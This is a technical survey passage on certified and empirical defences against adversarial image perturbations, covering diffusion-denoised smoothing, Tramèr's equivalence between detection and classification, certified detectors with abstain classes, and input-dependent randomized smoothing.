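*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purifiers on web-shop pages given to AI agents, and it at least checks whether its attack had run long enough. Continuing the attack on 20 pages lowered one purifier's accuracy by 2.5 points and another's by 15. Both estimates are rough because there were so few pages, but the attack on the second purifier had evidently not finished. The paper also raises the perturbation budget to 128/255, which is enough to turn every page into the same grey rectangle. The two purifiers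 still scored 30% and 35% on ten pages, so either guessing explains those scores or the attack still failed to find perturbations that work.

### Putting the denoiser inside the smoothed classifier

An ordinary network is a poor base classifier for randomized smoothing because it was not trained on images with the noise that smoothing adds. In 2020, Salman and colleagues proposed denoised smoothing, which puts a denoiser D in front of the network f and treats the pair as the base classifier, h(u) = f(D(u)). Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a publicly available diffusion model as the denoiser.

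To certify an answer, the defender smooths h around x' as usual. D cleans each noisy copy, f labels it, and the smoothing theorem gives the radius from the vote shares. The theorem holds for every function that assigns classes to images, so it applies to h regardless of how D and f work.

The proof never compares D's output with x. Suppose the denoiser turns noisy copies of one panda into photographs of other pandas. If 99% of the votes are for "panda" and 1% for "gibbon", the radius at σ = 0.5 is 1.16. A worse denoiser that produces something gibbon-like 30% of the time reduces the radius to 0.26. The certificate is valid in both cases, so if the adversary added a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of at most the certified radius, the smoothed classifier would have given the unknown x the same label.

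The defender must add the smoothing noise to x' before purifying it. If the defender purified x' first and then smoothed around the result, the certificate would apply to a ball around the purified image. That ball might not contain x, and a small change to x' could move the ball a long way.

DiffPure also adds its noise first, so a defender could run it many times on each input and certify the majority vote, but the noise is too weak to certify robustness to the attacks in question. At its CIFAR-10 setting, σ is about 0.17 on the 0-to-1 scale. Even a unanimous vote over 100,000 copies would certify an ℓ2 radius of only about 0.65 (at 99.9% confidence), while the ℓ∞ adversary can add perturbations of ℓ2 length 1.74.

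### Certified accuracy with a denoiser

The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent, at each ℓ2 radius, using the best noise level for that radius. The rows show the methods of Cohen and colleagues, Salman and colleagues, and Carlini and colleagues, in that order. *DensePure* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) denoises each noisy copy 40 times with different random draws and takes a vote among the results.

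| Base classifier | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on noisy images | 49.0 | 37.0 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.0 |
| Custom denoiser and standard network | 33.0 | 14.0 | 6.0 | – | – |
| Diffusion denoiser, one step | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| DensePure | 77.8 | 67.0 | 54.6 | 42.2 | 25.8 |

The last two rows come from different samples, of 1,000 and 500 images. On their own sample, Xiao and colleagues measured 74.0% for the one-step method at radius 0.5 and 31.0% at radius 2.0, so DensePure's gains on the same images are about 4 and 11 points. DensePure needs 4 million denoiser evaluations per certificate, compared with 10,000 for the one-step method, because it uses ten denoising steps in each of 40 runs on each of 10,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet image.

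On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 79.3% at a radius of 0.25 and 65.5% at 0.5 after fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images. DensePure reached 76.6% and 64.6% at the same radii without fine-tuning. Carlini and colleagues owe part of their accuracy to large classifiers trained on additional data, but a network trained only on CIFAR-10 and then fine-tuned still reached 76.7% at 0.25.

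Carlini and colleagues apply the diffusion model once to each noisy copy, which gives a blurry but mostly faithful picture. Running the full sequence of random steps gives a sharper picture with invented details, which the classifier labels correctly less often. But more steps can help if the sampler is deterministic and adds no fresh noise. One of their CIFAR-10 classifiers correctly labelled 53.8% of images denoised this way from σ = 1.0, compared with 35.8% after a single step.

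Denoised images differ from those the classifier was trained on, a mismatch known as covariate shift. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) aims to correct it. A denoiser isn't always the best choice, however. In the paper's comparison on MNIST, at σ = 0.25 and a radius of 0.75, a pretrained diffusion denoiser gives a certified accuracy of 90.2%, while SmoothMix, which trains the classifier specifically for smoothing, gives 96.9%.

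In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) let the denoising process adapt to the input. They treat each denoising step as a release of slightly noisy information about the image. They then add up the input's effect over all the steps using differential privacy, a theory that limits how much such releases reveal. The total yields a certificate, and they report higher certified and ordinary accuracy on ImageNet under ℓ2 attacks. *Beyond Classification* (2025) evaluates denoised smoothing on tasks other than classification.

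### When reverse diffusion returns the right label

Xiao and colleagues also ask why diffusion denoisers work so well. Suppose an ideal diffusion model receives an attacked image x_a, scaled to match noise level σ, and runs its random denoising steps. They prove that it returns a given image x with a probability density proportional to

p(x) · exp(−‖x − x_a‖² / (2σ²)),

where p is the density of clean images. By Bayes' rule, this is the distribution of the original if x_a were a clean image plus Gaussian noise. The model therefore treats the adversary's perturbation as random noise and favours originals that are common and close to x_a.

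The proof assumes that clean images have a twice continuously differentiable density p and a finite average squared length. It also assumes technical limits on how fast the diffusion equations can change. Real images fit these conditions only approximately, because stored pixels are whole numbers rather than continuous values. If natural photographs lie on a thin surface within the space of all pixel arrays, they have no density in that space.

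To say when the label is right, Xiao and colleagues simplify the purifier so that it always returns the single most probable original. Let x₀ be the clean image and x₁ any image that the classifier labels differently. The purified image has the label of x₀ if, for every such x₁,

(x_a − x₀)·(x₁ − x₀) < σ² log(p(x₀)/p(x₁)) + ‖x₁ − x₀‖²/2.

An adversary moves straight from x₀ towards an x₁ at distance 1, with σ = 0.5. If both images are equally common, the purifier ranks x₀ above x₁ until the adversary has moved 0.5. This limit rises to 0.85 if x₀ is four times as common as x₁ and drops to 0.15 if it is a quarter as common. An unusual panda next to a common kind of gibbon photograph is therefore easy to attack, and stronger noise makes this worse because σ² multiplies the effect of rarity. The theorem guarantees a useful distance only if images with the right label are common enough and far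 enough from images with other labels. Nobody knows p for photographs, so a defender cannot check this condition for a particular input.

The condition above is sufficient for the purifier to lead to the right class, but not necessary, because x_a may fail it for x₀ and satisfy it for another image with the same label. Xiao and colleagues show an attacked image that purification turns into a different clean image of the correct class. They also write that a diffusion model can return the corresponding clean sample with high probability when that sample's density is high enough. This cannot hold for both of two equally common originals that are equally far from x_a, since the formula gives them the same density.

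A real diffusion model only approximates the ideal one. Xiao and colleagues relate the gap between the two to the training loss, which would be zero for a perfect model. But that loss is an average over noised clean images, and an adversary can search for inputs where the network's error is unusually large. DensePure's certified accuracies do not rely on this gap being small, because Xiao and colleagues compute them from vote counts with the smoothing theorem, which makes no assumption about p.

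## Detectors that try to tell attacked inputs from clean ones

A detector is a function that takes the received input x' and either accepts it or rejects it as attacked. The defender is usually assumed to have no label showing whether x' was attacked, but researchers have often tried to compute one from x' itself.

No detector can catch every attack without also rejecting some clean inputs. If an adversary turns one frame from a fixed camera into an exact copy of another clean frame of the same scene, a detector that rejects the result must also reject the second frame when it is unaltered. This attack does no harm, because both frames have the same label. A defender therefore needs a detector that accepts clean inputs and rejects the attacked inputs that the classifier would otherwise mislabel.

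### Ten early detectors

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors from seven papers, mostly on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They considered an adversary who doesn't know that the detector exists, one who knows how the defender trained it but not the resulting parameters, and one who knows everything about it. None of the detectors withstood the adversary who knew everything.

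One of the ten detectors was a classifier retrained with an extra class for adversarial examples. On MNIST it caught 98.5% of attacks by an adversary unaware of the detector. Carlini and Wagner then attacked the retrained network and succeeded every time, while the average ℓ2 size of the perturbation rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. When the detector was a separate network, they combined it with the classifier into one function, adding an output that is the largest whenever the detector rejects the input. An ordinary attack on this function finds inputs that fool both networks. Attackers of purifiers similarly target the purifier and the classifier together.

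Another detector used principal component analysis, which re-expresses images in components ordered by how much the images vary along each one. Attacked MNIST digits had unusually large values in the last components. This difference was an artifact of the dataset, because the border pixels of MNIST images are nearly always exactly zero and the attacks had changed them. It disappeared on CIFAR-10.

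The detector that best resisted attack ran the classifier many times with random units switched off and rejected inputs on which the outputs disagreed. It caught 60% of the examples from the first attack designed against it. A second attack, which averaged the loss over many random draws, succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, this attack needed perturbations about five times as large as those that fool the undefended network, but people still could not see them.

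Carlini and Wagner concluded that no known intrinsic property separated adversarial images from natural ones. But their attacks broke ten particular detector designs, and a better design might have withstood them.

### Robust error with and without detection

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) gives a more general reason for doubt by relating detectors to classifiers. Let f be an ordinary classifier, and let g be a classifier with a detector, so that g returns either a class or ⊥, which means it rejects the input. Let x be a clean input with true label y.

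- The ordinary error of f or g is the share of clean inputs on which its output is not y. Rejecting a clean input counts as an error.
- The robust error of f at budget ε is the share of clean inputs x for which f(z) ≠ y for at least one z within ε of x.
- The robust error with detection of g at budget ε is the share of clean inputs x for which g(x) ≠ y, or for which g(z) is neither y nor ⊥ for at least one z within ε of x.

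Robust accuracy is one minus the robust error. A detector that rejects everything has a robust accuracy of zero because g must classify the clean input correctly.

Even if g had no robust error, it would not fully separate attacked inputs from clean ones. It would accept every clean input, so any input it rejected must have been altered. It would also label every accepted input correctly, but some of those inputs could still have been attacked.

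### Turning a detector into a classifier

Suppose g has robust error β with detection at budget ε. Tramèr uses g to build a classifier f that never rejects and whose robust error at budget ε/2 is at most β. Given a received input x', f works as follows.

1. Compute g(x'). If g returns a class, return that class.
2. If g rejects x', search for any input z within ε/2 of x' that g accepts, and return g(z).
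3. If there is no such z, return a random class.

To prove the bound, take a clean input x on which g succeeds at budget ε. Then g(x) = y, and g returns either y or ⊥ on every input within ε of x. The adversary sends some x' within ε/2 of x. If g accepts x', its answer must be y.

If g rejects x', the search always succeeds, because x lies within ε/2 of x' and g accepts it. The search may return a different point z, but z is also within ε/2 of x', so by the triangle inequality it is within ε of x. Since g accepts z, it must give z the label y. So f returns y on everything the adversary can send from x, and f can fail only on clean inputs where g fails. The ordinary error of f is also no higher than that of g, because f copies g whenever g accepts.

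The construction recovers the label without recovering x, because every accepted point in the search region gets the correct label. Tramèr compares it to decoding an error-correcting code. If each bit is sent three times, a receiver can correct only one flip but can detect two, because two flips never turn 000 into 111.

A one-dimensional example shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose each input is a single brightness between 0 and 1, and there are two clean inputs, 0.2 labelled "dark" and 0.8 labelled "light". The detector g returns "dark" up to 0.3 and "light" from 0.7, and rejects everything between. An adversary who starts from 0.2 must move by 0.5 to get the answer "light", so g has no robust error at a budget of 0.4. The classifier f then searches within 0.2 of the input x' it receives.

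| Received input x' | Output of g | Accepted points within 0.2 of x' | Output of f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | dark | no search needed | dark |
| 0.40 | ⊥ | 0.20 to 0.30, all dark | dark |
| 0.50 | ⊥ | 0.30 (dark) and 0.70 (light) | either |
| 0.60 | ⊥ | 0.70 to 0.80, all light | light |

The input 0.50 is 0.3 from each clean input. An adversary with a budget of 0.4 can reach it from either one, so g rejects it. The classifier f has to choose a class and may choose the wrong one, but an adversary with a budget of 0.2 cannot reach 0.50.

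### The reverse construction

Tramèr also proves the converse. Given a classifier f with robust error β at ε/2, let g reject x' if f gives a different label to any point within ε/2 of x', and otherwise return f(x'). Suppose f is robust at a clean input x with label y. Then f labels every point within ε/2 of x as y, so g accepts x and labels it correctly. If the adversary sends an x' within ε of x, the midpoint of x and x' is within ε/2 of both, so f labels the midpoint y. g accepts x' only if f gives x' the same label as the midpoint, so g either rejects x' or labels it y.

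In the example, a classifier with its boundary at 0.5 produces a detector that rejects every input between 0.3 and 0.7. This detector is the same as the original g except at the end points.

This direction loses some ordinary accuracy, because g rejects a clean input whenever f changes its answer nearby. The proof also needs a midpoint. Midpoints always exist under a norm, but Tramèr states the theorem for an arbitrary metric, and some metrics lack them.

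Together, the two theorems imply that robust detection at budget ε is as hard as robust classification at ε/2 if computation is unlimited. They do not prove that either is impossible. Detection still has an advantage, since a defender who may reject inputs can withstand an adversary with twice the budget.

The same factor of two appears in the distances between classes. A defender who knew every clean input could accept only those inputs. This would work whenever clean inputs of different classes are more than ε apart, while naming the class of every received input requires more than 2ε (the argument for detection is a reconstruction). Yang and colleagues found that the closest CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are 54 steps apart, so perfect detection on the training images would be possible for perturbations of up to 53 steps per pixel, and perfect classification for up to 26.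 However, a detector that accepts only known images would reject almost every new photograph.

Limits on classifiers carry over to detectors too. If every classifier with ordinary error of at most α has a robust error of at least β at budget ε, then every detector with ordinary error of at most α has a robust error of at least β at 2ε. (Tramèr prints ε/2 for the detector's budget, but the theorem gives 2ε.)

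### Why the search may be infeasible

The classifier built from g is rarely usable because its second step is a search for an accepted point. If g includes a deep network, this search is a non-convex optimisation problem that no known method is sure to solve quickly. With a detection budget of 8 steps, the search radius is 4 steps, so each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image has up to nine options, giving up to about 10^2931 candidate images. Gradient descent may well find an accepted one, as it often does for attackers, but the proof requires the search to succeed on every x' the adversary might choose.

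One could therefore object that a good detector implies nothing about practical classifiers. Tramèr answers that the construction needs no training data beyond the detector's, and data seems to be the scarce resource, since adversarial training already succeeds on the training images. Researchers have also proved, for an artificial task with Gaussian data, that robust classification needs more examples than standard classification, however much computation is available.

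This evidence falls short of proof. Tramèr acknowledges that for some contrived problems any robust classifier must be computationally inefficient, and says that nobody knows whether extra computation would help on ordinary images. For the same reason, proving that robust classification is computationally hard on some problem does not show that detection is hard there.

### What published detectors implied

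The reduction gives a quick plausibility check. If a detector's claimed robust accuracy at ε is correct, there must be a classifier, however slow, with at least that robust accuracy at ε/2. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. For many of them, the papers reported only error rates, so he used the sum of three rates as an upper bound on robust error: clean inputs rejected, attacks missed and clean inputs misclassified. This sum counts some failures twice, so it understates the robust accuracy the papers claimed.

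The table shows the eight detectors tested on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the accuracy, under attack at half the budget, of the best classifier Tramèr knew of that was trained without extra data.

| Norm | Detector's budget | Claimed robust accuracy with detection | Half the budget | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 1.7 | at least 90% | 0.85 | 66% |
| ℓ2 | 2.7 | at least 43% | 1.35 | 36% |
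| ℓ2 | 2.9 | at least 75% | 1.45 | 30% |
| ℓ2 | 4.0 | at least 56% | 2.0 | 10% |
| ℓ∞ | 4/255 | at least 96% | 2/255 | 85% |
| ℓ∞ | 8/255 | at least 66% | 4/255 | 79% |
| ℓ∞ | 20/255 | at least 81% | 10/255 | 59% |
| ℓ∞ | 26/255 | at least 80% | 13/255 | 44% |

Seven of the eight detectors imply a classifier better than any then known. Including the other two datasets, MNIST and ImageNet, the total is 12 of 14 detectors. None of their papers claimed a breakthrough in classification. Tramèr's main explanation is that most of the papers tested only fixed attacks that ignored the detector. Other researchers had already broken several of the detectors.

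One claim on MNIST, that a detector achieved a robust accuracy of at least 74% at an ℓ2 budget of 8.9, was implausible even without the reduction. That budget is larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so the adversary can often send a clean image of another digit, and a detector that accepts clean inputs has to accept it.

The CIFAR-10 comparison uses a classifier from 2021. Better classifiers would narrow some of the gaps, but the largest are unlikely to have closed. The last two rows imply about 80% accuracy at budgets of 10/255 and 13/255, and therefore at least about that at the smaller budget of 8/255. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gave 66.6% as the best known accuracy at 8/255, and the diffusion purifiers that Du and colleagues attacked in 2026 scored far lower.

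### Certified detectors

Adaptive attacks had broken most detectors, so Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter argued in *Provably robust classification of adversarial examples with detection* that a detector needs a proof. They trained a network with an extra "abstain" class so that bound propagation can prove that every permitted perturbation of a clean image gets either the right class or "abstain".

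*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2022) gives the condition for certifying a network that can abstain. Let s_y, s_a and s_k be the network's scores for the true class, the abstain class and some wrong class k. An ordinary certificate requires s_y to exceed s_k at every input in the ball around x. With an abstain class, at least one of s_y and s_a must exceed s_k at each of those inputs, because the network then cannot output k.

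The verifier searches for a weighted average of the two differences that stays positive over the whole ball. The larger of two numbers is never below their weighted average, so finding one proves the condition. Suppose that, during an attack, s_y − s_k falls steadily from 2 to −1 while s_a − s_k rises steadily from −1 to 2. Neither difference stays positive, but their mean is 0.5 throughout, so k never has the highest score.

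An evaluator computes this certificate around a clean image with a known label. In deployment, the defender sees only the network's output, which is either a class or an abstention. An abstention does not prove that the input was attacked, because the network may also abstain on clean images.

On CIFAR-10, Sheikholeslami and colleagues report a provable robust error below 63.63% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and below 67.92% at 16/255. The corresponding errors on clean images were already 55.6% and 66.37%, so most of the failures occurred without an attack.

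Tramèr compared these results with a certified classifier at half the budget. He reports that the detector's certified accuracy is 37% at 8/255, compared with 39% for the classifier at 4/255, and 32% at 16/255, compared with 33% for the classifier at 8/255. Each pair agrees within about two points, as expected from the reduction. By these figures, the option to abstain raises certified accuracy at 8/255 by about four points.

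He cautions that the reduction is less informative about certified defences. With unlimited computation, anyone can certify a robust classifier by checking every point in the ball, so it would not be surprising if a slow certified classifier far better than the known ones existed. The close match is therefore suggestive at best. The reduction also doesn't account for a practical advantage of the certified detector, which runs as an ordinary network and needs no search.

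A defender can build a detector from a certified classifier by rejecting every input that gets no certificate. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2018) presents such a method, which is guaranteed to detect all adversarial examples, though it also flags some clean inputs.

Baharlouei and colleagues use several abstain classes instead of one and report gains in verified accuracy of more than 5% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on MNIST. A network with one more layer could merge the abstain classes and compute the same answers, but bound propagation gets looser with every layer, so the gain comes from easier verification. Their comparison under actual attacks is less reliable, because it lists 63.63% as the success rate of a PGD attack on the earlier detector at 8/255, while Sheikholeslami and colleagues report that number as the provable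 error. Provable error can be higher than the success rate of any attack.

Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) show in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* that, in the two-class problem they analyse, an abstain option can improve robustness only by worsening performance on unperturbed inputs. This tradeoff holds however the designer chooses the region in which to abstain, so better training cannot remove it.

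### Detecting attacks in batches

In more recent claims for detection, the defender tends to have more to work with than a single x'. Palumbo and colleagues let the defender collect a batch of unlabelled, possibly attacked test inputs and train on them before answering, which is called transduction. When the defender can also reject inputs, they report a robust accuracy of 73.9% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with the 66.6% quoted above for classifiers that cannot reject. Tramèr's theorem does not strictly cover a defence that retrains on its test inputs, but it suggests that a classifier at 4/255 is a fairer comparison. The best one in his table scored 79%.

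Palumbo and colleagues base their theory on a version of Tramèr's reverse construction. Their guarantee requires a classifier whose output is constant within ε/3 of a particular point, one third of the way from the clean input x to the perturbed input x'. The defender does not know x, so cannot locate this point, and knows only that it lies within 2ε/3 of x'. The algorithm therefore requires a constant output around every point it could be. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no available classifier that meets this requirement, in which case the defence returns nothing.

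*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Gluch et al., 2025) uses cryptographic tools to study a theoretical setting with no perturbation budget. The adversary sends a batch of arbitrary inputs, and the defender may flag the whole batch. A successful defence must not flag batches of clean data, and it must make few errors on any batch it does not flag. The adversary therefore has to find inputs that the classifier gets wrong and that the defender cannot distinguish from clean ones.

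Whether a defender can tell attacked inputs from clean ones depends on the learning task. If the set of candidate classifiers is simple enough (has bounded VC dimension), a defence exists against all attackers. But a task constructed using fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, has an efficient attack that fools every efficient defender with inputs indistinguishable from clean data. Neither the defence nor the attack is known to exist for photographs. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) continue this line of work in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* by comparing detection with mitigation.

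## Smoothing noise chosen for each input

A defender who cannot tell attacked inputs from clean ones must apply the same rule to every received input x'. This is easy in ordinary randomized smoothing, where the defender fixes the noise level σ in advance. Several research groups have let σ depend on the input, which can give larger certified radii. The evaluator then certifies a clean input x with noise level σ(x), but the deployed classifier receives only x' and must use σ(x'). The two levels may differ, and the usual smoothing theorem does not cover that case.

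### Why the noise level should vary

*Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2020) compares three inputs of the same class at different distances from the decision boundary. For the input far from the boundary, more noise would leave the vote unchanged and give a larger certified radius. For a closer input, the same noise pushes some of the noisy copies across the boundary and reduces the correct class's lead. For an input right next to the boundary, it can make the wrong class win, so no single σ suits all three.

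A small constant σ also limits the certified radius. At σ = 0.12, an input cannot get a radius of 0.5 even if all 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label. A large constant σ lowers accuracy, and some classes lose more than others. Súkeník and colleagues cite measurements by Mohapatra and colleagues in which accuracy at σ = 0.12 was 67% for cats, the worst class, and 92% for the best class. At σ = 1, it was 22% for cats and 68% for ships. Strong noise shrinks compact decision regions and enlarges the regions around them, and cats seem to lie mostly in compact regions.

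Alfarra and colleagues therefore choose σ separately for each input by gradient ascent on the certified radius. Starting from a default σ, they estimate the vote shares from noisy copies of the input, compute how the radius would change with σ, adjust σ slightly to increase the radius, and repeat. This lowered σ from 0.5 to 0.368 for one image and raised it from 0.25 to 0.423 for another. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) also finds that the best σ varies widely across the CIFAR-10 test images, even with a single fixed base classifier.

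### A valid radius for a different classifier

Let g_x be the smoothed classifier that uses the noise level σ(x) on every input. The certificate at x applies to g_x. A defender who recomputes σ for each input runs a different classifier, whose output at x' is g_{x'}(x').

A one-dimensional example shows the gap. Suppose the base classifier outputs B on the interval from 0.95 to 1.05 and A everywhere else. The noise rule gives σ = 1 at x = 0 and σ = 0.02 at x' = 1.

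At x = 0, about 2.4% of the noisy copies land in the interval, so p_A is about 0.976. With two classes, the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) is about 1.97. An evaluator would record that no perturbation smaller than 1.97 can change the answer "A".

At x' = 1, the noise is so weak that nearly every copy stays within 0.05 of the input, and the vote goes to B with a probability of about 0.99. The answer has changed even though the input moved by only 1, which is well inside the stated radius.

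The theorem of Cohen and colleagues holds for g_0, but g_0 is not the deployed classifier. With σ fixed at 1, B never gets more than 4% of the votes at any point on the line, so g_0 returns A everywhere.

The error harms the defender whichever of the two inputs is clean. If the clean input is 0 and the adversary sends 1, an attack succeeds that the evaluator had counted as impossible. If the clean input is 1 and the adversary sends 0, the defender computes a run-time radius of 1.97, compares it with a budget of, say, 1.2, and concludes that the deployed classifier would also have assigned A to the clean input, when it would have assigned B.

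The choice of σ in the example is plausible. Alfarra and colleagues first fix a label using the default noise, then look for the σ that maximises the radius for that label. If the default σ is small, the label at 1 is B, and only weak noise gives it a useful radius because the B interval is so narrow. At 0 the label is A, and the stated radius keeps growing with σ, reaching about 4.2 at σ = 2. Súkeník and colleagues point out that this objective often has no maximum, so the chosen σ depends on where the search starts and when it stops.

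They give their own two-dimensional counterexample. The base classifier returns class 1 inside the unit disc and class 0 outside it. For an input at distance 50 from the centre, a long enough search yields a certified radius far above 50. The centre of the disc lies within that radius, but the method classifies it as 1 when the starting noise level is 0.25.

### Remembering earlier inputs

In a later version of their paper, Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge the problem and add a memory that stores every input received, its predicted class and its certified region. For each new input, the defender computes σ, the class and the region as before, then checks the region against the stored ones.

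1. If the region overlaps no stored region of a different class, the defender stores the result unchanged.
2. If the new input lies inside a stored region of a different class, it takes the stored class, and its own region shrinks until it fits inside the stored one.
3. If the new input lies outside such a region but the two regions overlap, it keeps its class, and its region shrinks until they no longer overlap.

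After this, no two stored regions with different classes can overlap, but the answers depend on the order in which inputs arrive. In the one-dimensional example, the input 1 has a region of radius about 0.045 when the defender processes it alone.

| Order of arrival | Result at 0 | Result at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, then 1 | A, radius 1.97 | A, radius 0.045 |
| 1, then 0 | A, radius 0.955 | B, radius 0.045 |

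Súkeník and colleagues say attackers could exploit this, because somebody who submits 0 early in the day makes the classifier answer A at 1 for everyone who comes later. They argue that a fair evaluation would have to report the worst result over all possible orderings of the test set. The defender must also store every earlier input, and devices that do not share a memory can contradict each other, so a certificate issued by one phone may be false on another. A camera that controls entry to a building would have to keep the same memory for its whole working life, because a restart would erase the regions that earlier certificates relied on. Súkeník and colleagues make a similar criticism of an earlier method by Wang and colleagues, which also assigns regions as inputs arrive.

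The memory also contains only received inputs, which limits its protection against attacks (this argument is a reconstruction). Suppose the clean input is 0, the memory is empty, and the adversary sends 1. The input 0 never arrives, so its large region is never stored, and the classifier outputs B. The radius of 1.97 protects 0 only if 0 arrived before its perturbed version. An evaluator who feeds clean test images into the memory and reports their radii is assuming this order.

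In the other direction, the memory does make the run-time certificate true, but only by overriding the label the clean input would otherwise get. If the adversary turns a clean 1 into 0, the defender stores a region of radius 1.97 labelled A. If the clean input arrives afterwards, the memory gives it the label A, whereas it would have got B if it had arrived first.

Súkeník and colleagues extend this objection, arguing that once the memory enforces the guarantee, any number could replace the radius formula. They estimate that a defender could give every CIFAR-10 test image a radius of 4 or 5 without any two regions overlapping, because 10,000 images are so sparse in that space. Such a method would beat every published result, but its radii would be meaningless.

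Alfarra and colleagues report that in their experiments the regions of two differently classified inputs never overlapped, so their figures are the same as they would be without the memory. But test images are a poor check for overlaps because they lie far apart, whereas an adversary chooses x' to fall inside the region around x.

For base classifiers trained using Cohen and colleagues' method, choosing σ per image at certification time raised certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 from 40.1% to 47.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 49.0% to 53.6% on ImageNet. Also choosing σ per image during training raised it to 50.4% and 58.4%, respectively. These figures give the share of test images x for which g_x is correct and constant within 0.5 of x, not the certified accuracy of a classifier that starts with an empty memory and sees only x'.

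### How fast σ may change

Súkeník and colleagues also try to certify the deployed classifier with no memory, by working out how much σ(x') may differ from σ(x). Like Cohen and colleagues, they look for the worst-case base classifier, the one that loses the most votes for class A when the input moves from x to x'.

With unequal noise levels, the boundary of this classifier is a sphere instead of a flat plane. If σ(x') is smaller than σ(x), the classifier answers B inside a ball and A outside. If σ(x') is larger, it answers A inside and B outside. Writing σ₀ for σ(x), σ₁ for σ(x') and δ for x' − x, the centre of the ball in the first case is at

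x + δ · σ₀² / (σ₀² − σ₁²).

With σ₀ = 1, σ₁ = 0.02 and δ = 1, the centre is at 1.0004. The B interval in the one-dimensional example is centred at 1, so it is almost exactly the worst case for those noise levels.

In high dimensions, even a tiny difference in noise level between two nearby inputs can change the smoothed classifier's prediction. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and Gaussian noise in that many dimensions has an almost constant length. At σ = 0.5, the noisy copies lie about 27.7 from the image, give or take 0.35. Suppose the base classifier answers B within 26.6 of the image and A further out. Only about 0.1% of the copies fall within that distance, so p_A is 0.999. A second input is almost identical to the first, but its σ is 5% lower, at 0.475. Its noisy copies lie about 26.3 away, and roughly four in five of them fall within the region labelled B, so the smoothed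 classifier returns B.

Súkeník and colleagues turn this into a limit on the ratio σ₁/σ₀. If σ₀ > σ₁ and N is the number of input values, then x' cannot be certified from x whenever

log(σ₁²/σ₀²) + 1 − σ₁²/σ₀² < 2 log(1 − p_A) / N.

The table gives the smallest ratio that escapes this condition.

| Dataset | p_A = 0.9 | p_A = 0.99 | p_A = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.946 | 0.924 | 0.908 |
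| CIFAR-10 | 0.973 | 0.961 | 0.953 |
| ImageNet | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.994 |

No pair of inputs can be certified below these ratios, however close together they are. Just above them, only very close pairs can be certified, so in practice the two noise levels must be closer still. For an ImageNet picture with p_A = 0.999, the noise level at every point in the certified ball must be within about half a per cent of the level at the centre. A similar limit applies when σ₁ is the larger noise level.

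As with constant noise, the limit applies only to proofs from the vote shares, and a particular network may be stable beyond it. Súkeník and colleagues show that, for a given σ₀ and p_A, the radius from such a proof never exceeds the one for constant noise. Varying σ can therefore help only by giving each input a better noise level at the centre, and that improvement has to make up for the loss caused by the variation around the centre.

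Their own method works within the restriction by requiring σ to change by a factor of at most e^(rR) over any distance R, for a small rate r. With r = 0.01, a move of length 1 changes σ by at most about 1%. To test a radius R, the defender checks the smallest and largest σ that the rate allows at that distance. The radius is valid if A wins the vote in both cases, because no other allowed σ at that distance can be worse.

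To choose σ, they use the average distance from the input to its 20 nearest training images. Isolated images get more noise, on the theory that they tend to lie further from the decision boundary. A defender can compute σ from x' and the training set alone, so the certificate applies to the classifier that runs. On their machine, this added at most 5 seconds to the 15 that an ordinary CIFAR-10 certificate took.

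The results are modest. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, varying the noise improved certified accuracy over constant noise at base levels of 0.12 and 0.25, mainly by making the drop at the largest certifiable radius less abrupt. At 0.50 it was generally worse than constant noise. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images did not change significantly (78.0% against 79.2% at the level of 0.25, for instance), and the differences in accuracy between classes stayed about the same. Numerical problems kept the researchers from running the method on ImageNet. It brought clear gains on artificial data designed to suit their rule for σ, and they think a better rule might help on images, but they conclude that input-dependent smoothing has limited potential.

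### Noise fixed by the clean input

*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, published by Hong and colleagues in October 2025, presents an alternative called UCAN, which gives every pixel its own noise level and its own offset, a fixed amount added to the pixel before the noise. The certified region extends further along the pixels with more noise, and the largest ball inside it has a radius equal to the smallest noise level times the ordinary radius for unit noise.

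A noise generator supplies the levels and offsets. Hong and colleagues test three kinds. The pattern-wise generator uses a fixed pattern with weak noise in the middle of the image and stronger noise towards the edges. The dataset-wise generator uses a network to learn one set of levels and offsets for all images. The certification-wise generator computes both from the image being certified. One small network produces the offsets μ(x), and a second takes x + μ(x) and produces the levels σ(x).

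Theorem 7 covers this last kind. Let f be any base classifier, and let σ(x) and μ(x) be any functions of the clean input. Give f the input x + σ(x)·ε + μ(x), where ε is standard noise and the multiplication is pixel by pixel. Suppose f returns class c_A with probability at least p_A and every other class with probability at most p_B. Then the smoothed classifier g returns c_A at x + δ for every δ with

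‖δ / σ(x)‖ ≤ R(p_A, p_B),

where the division is also pixel by pixel and R is the radius formula for ε.

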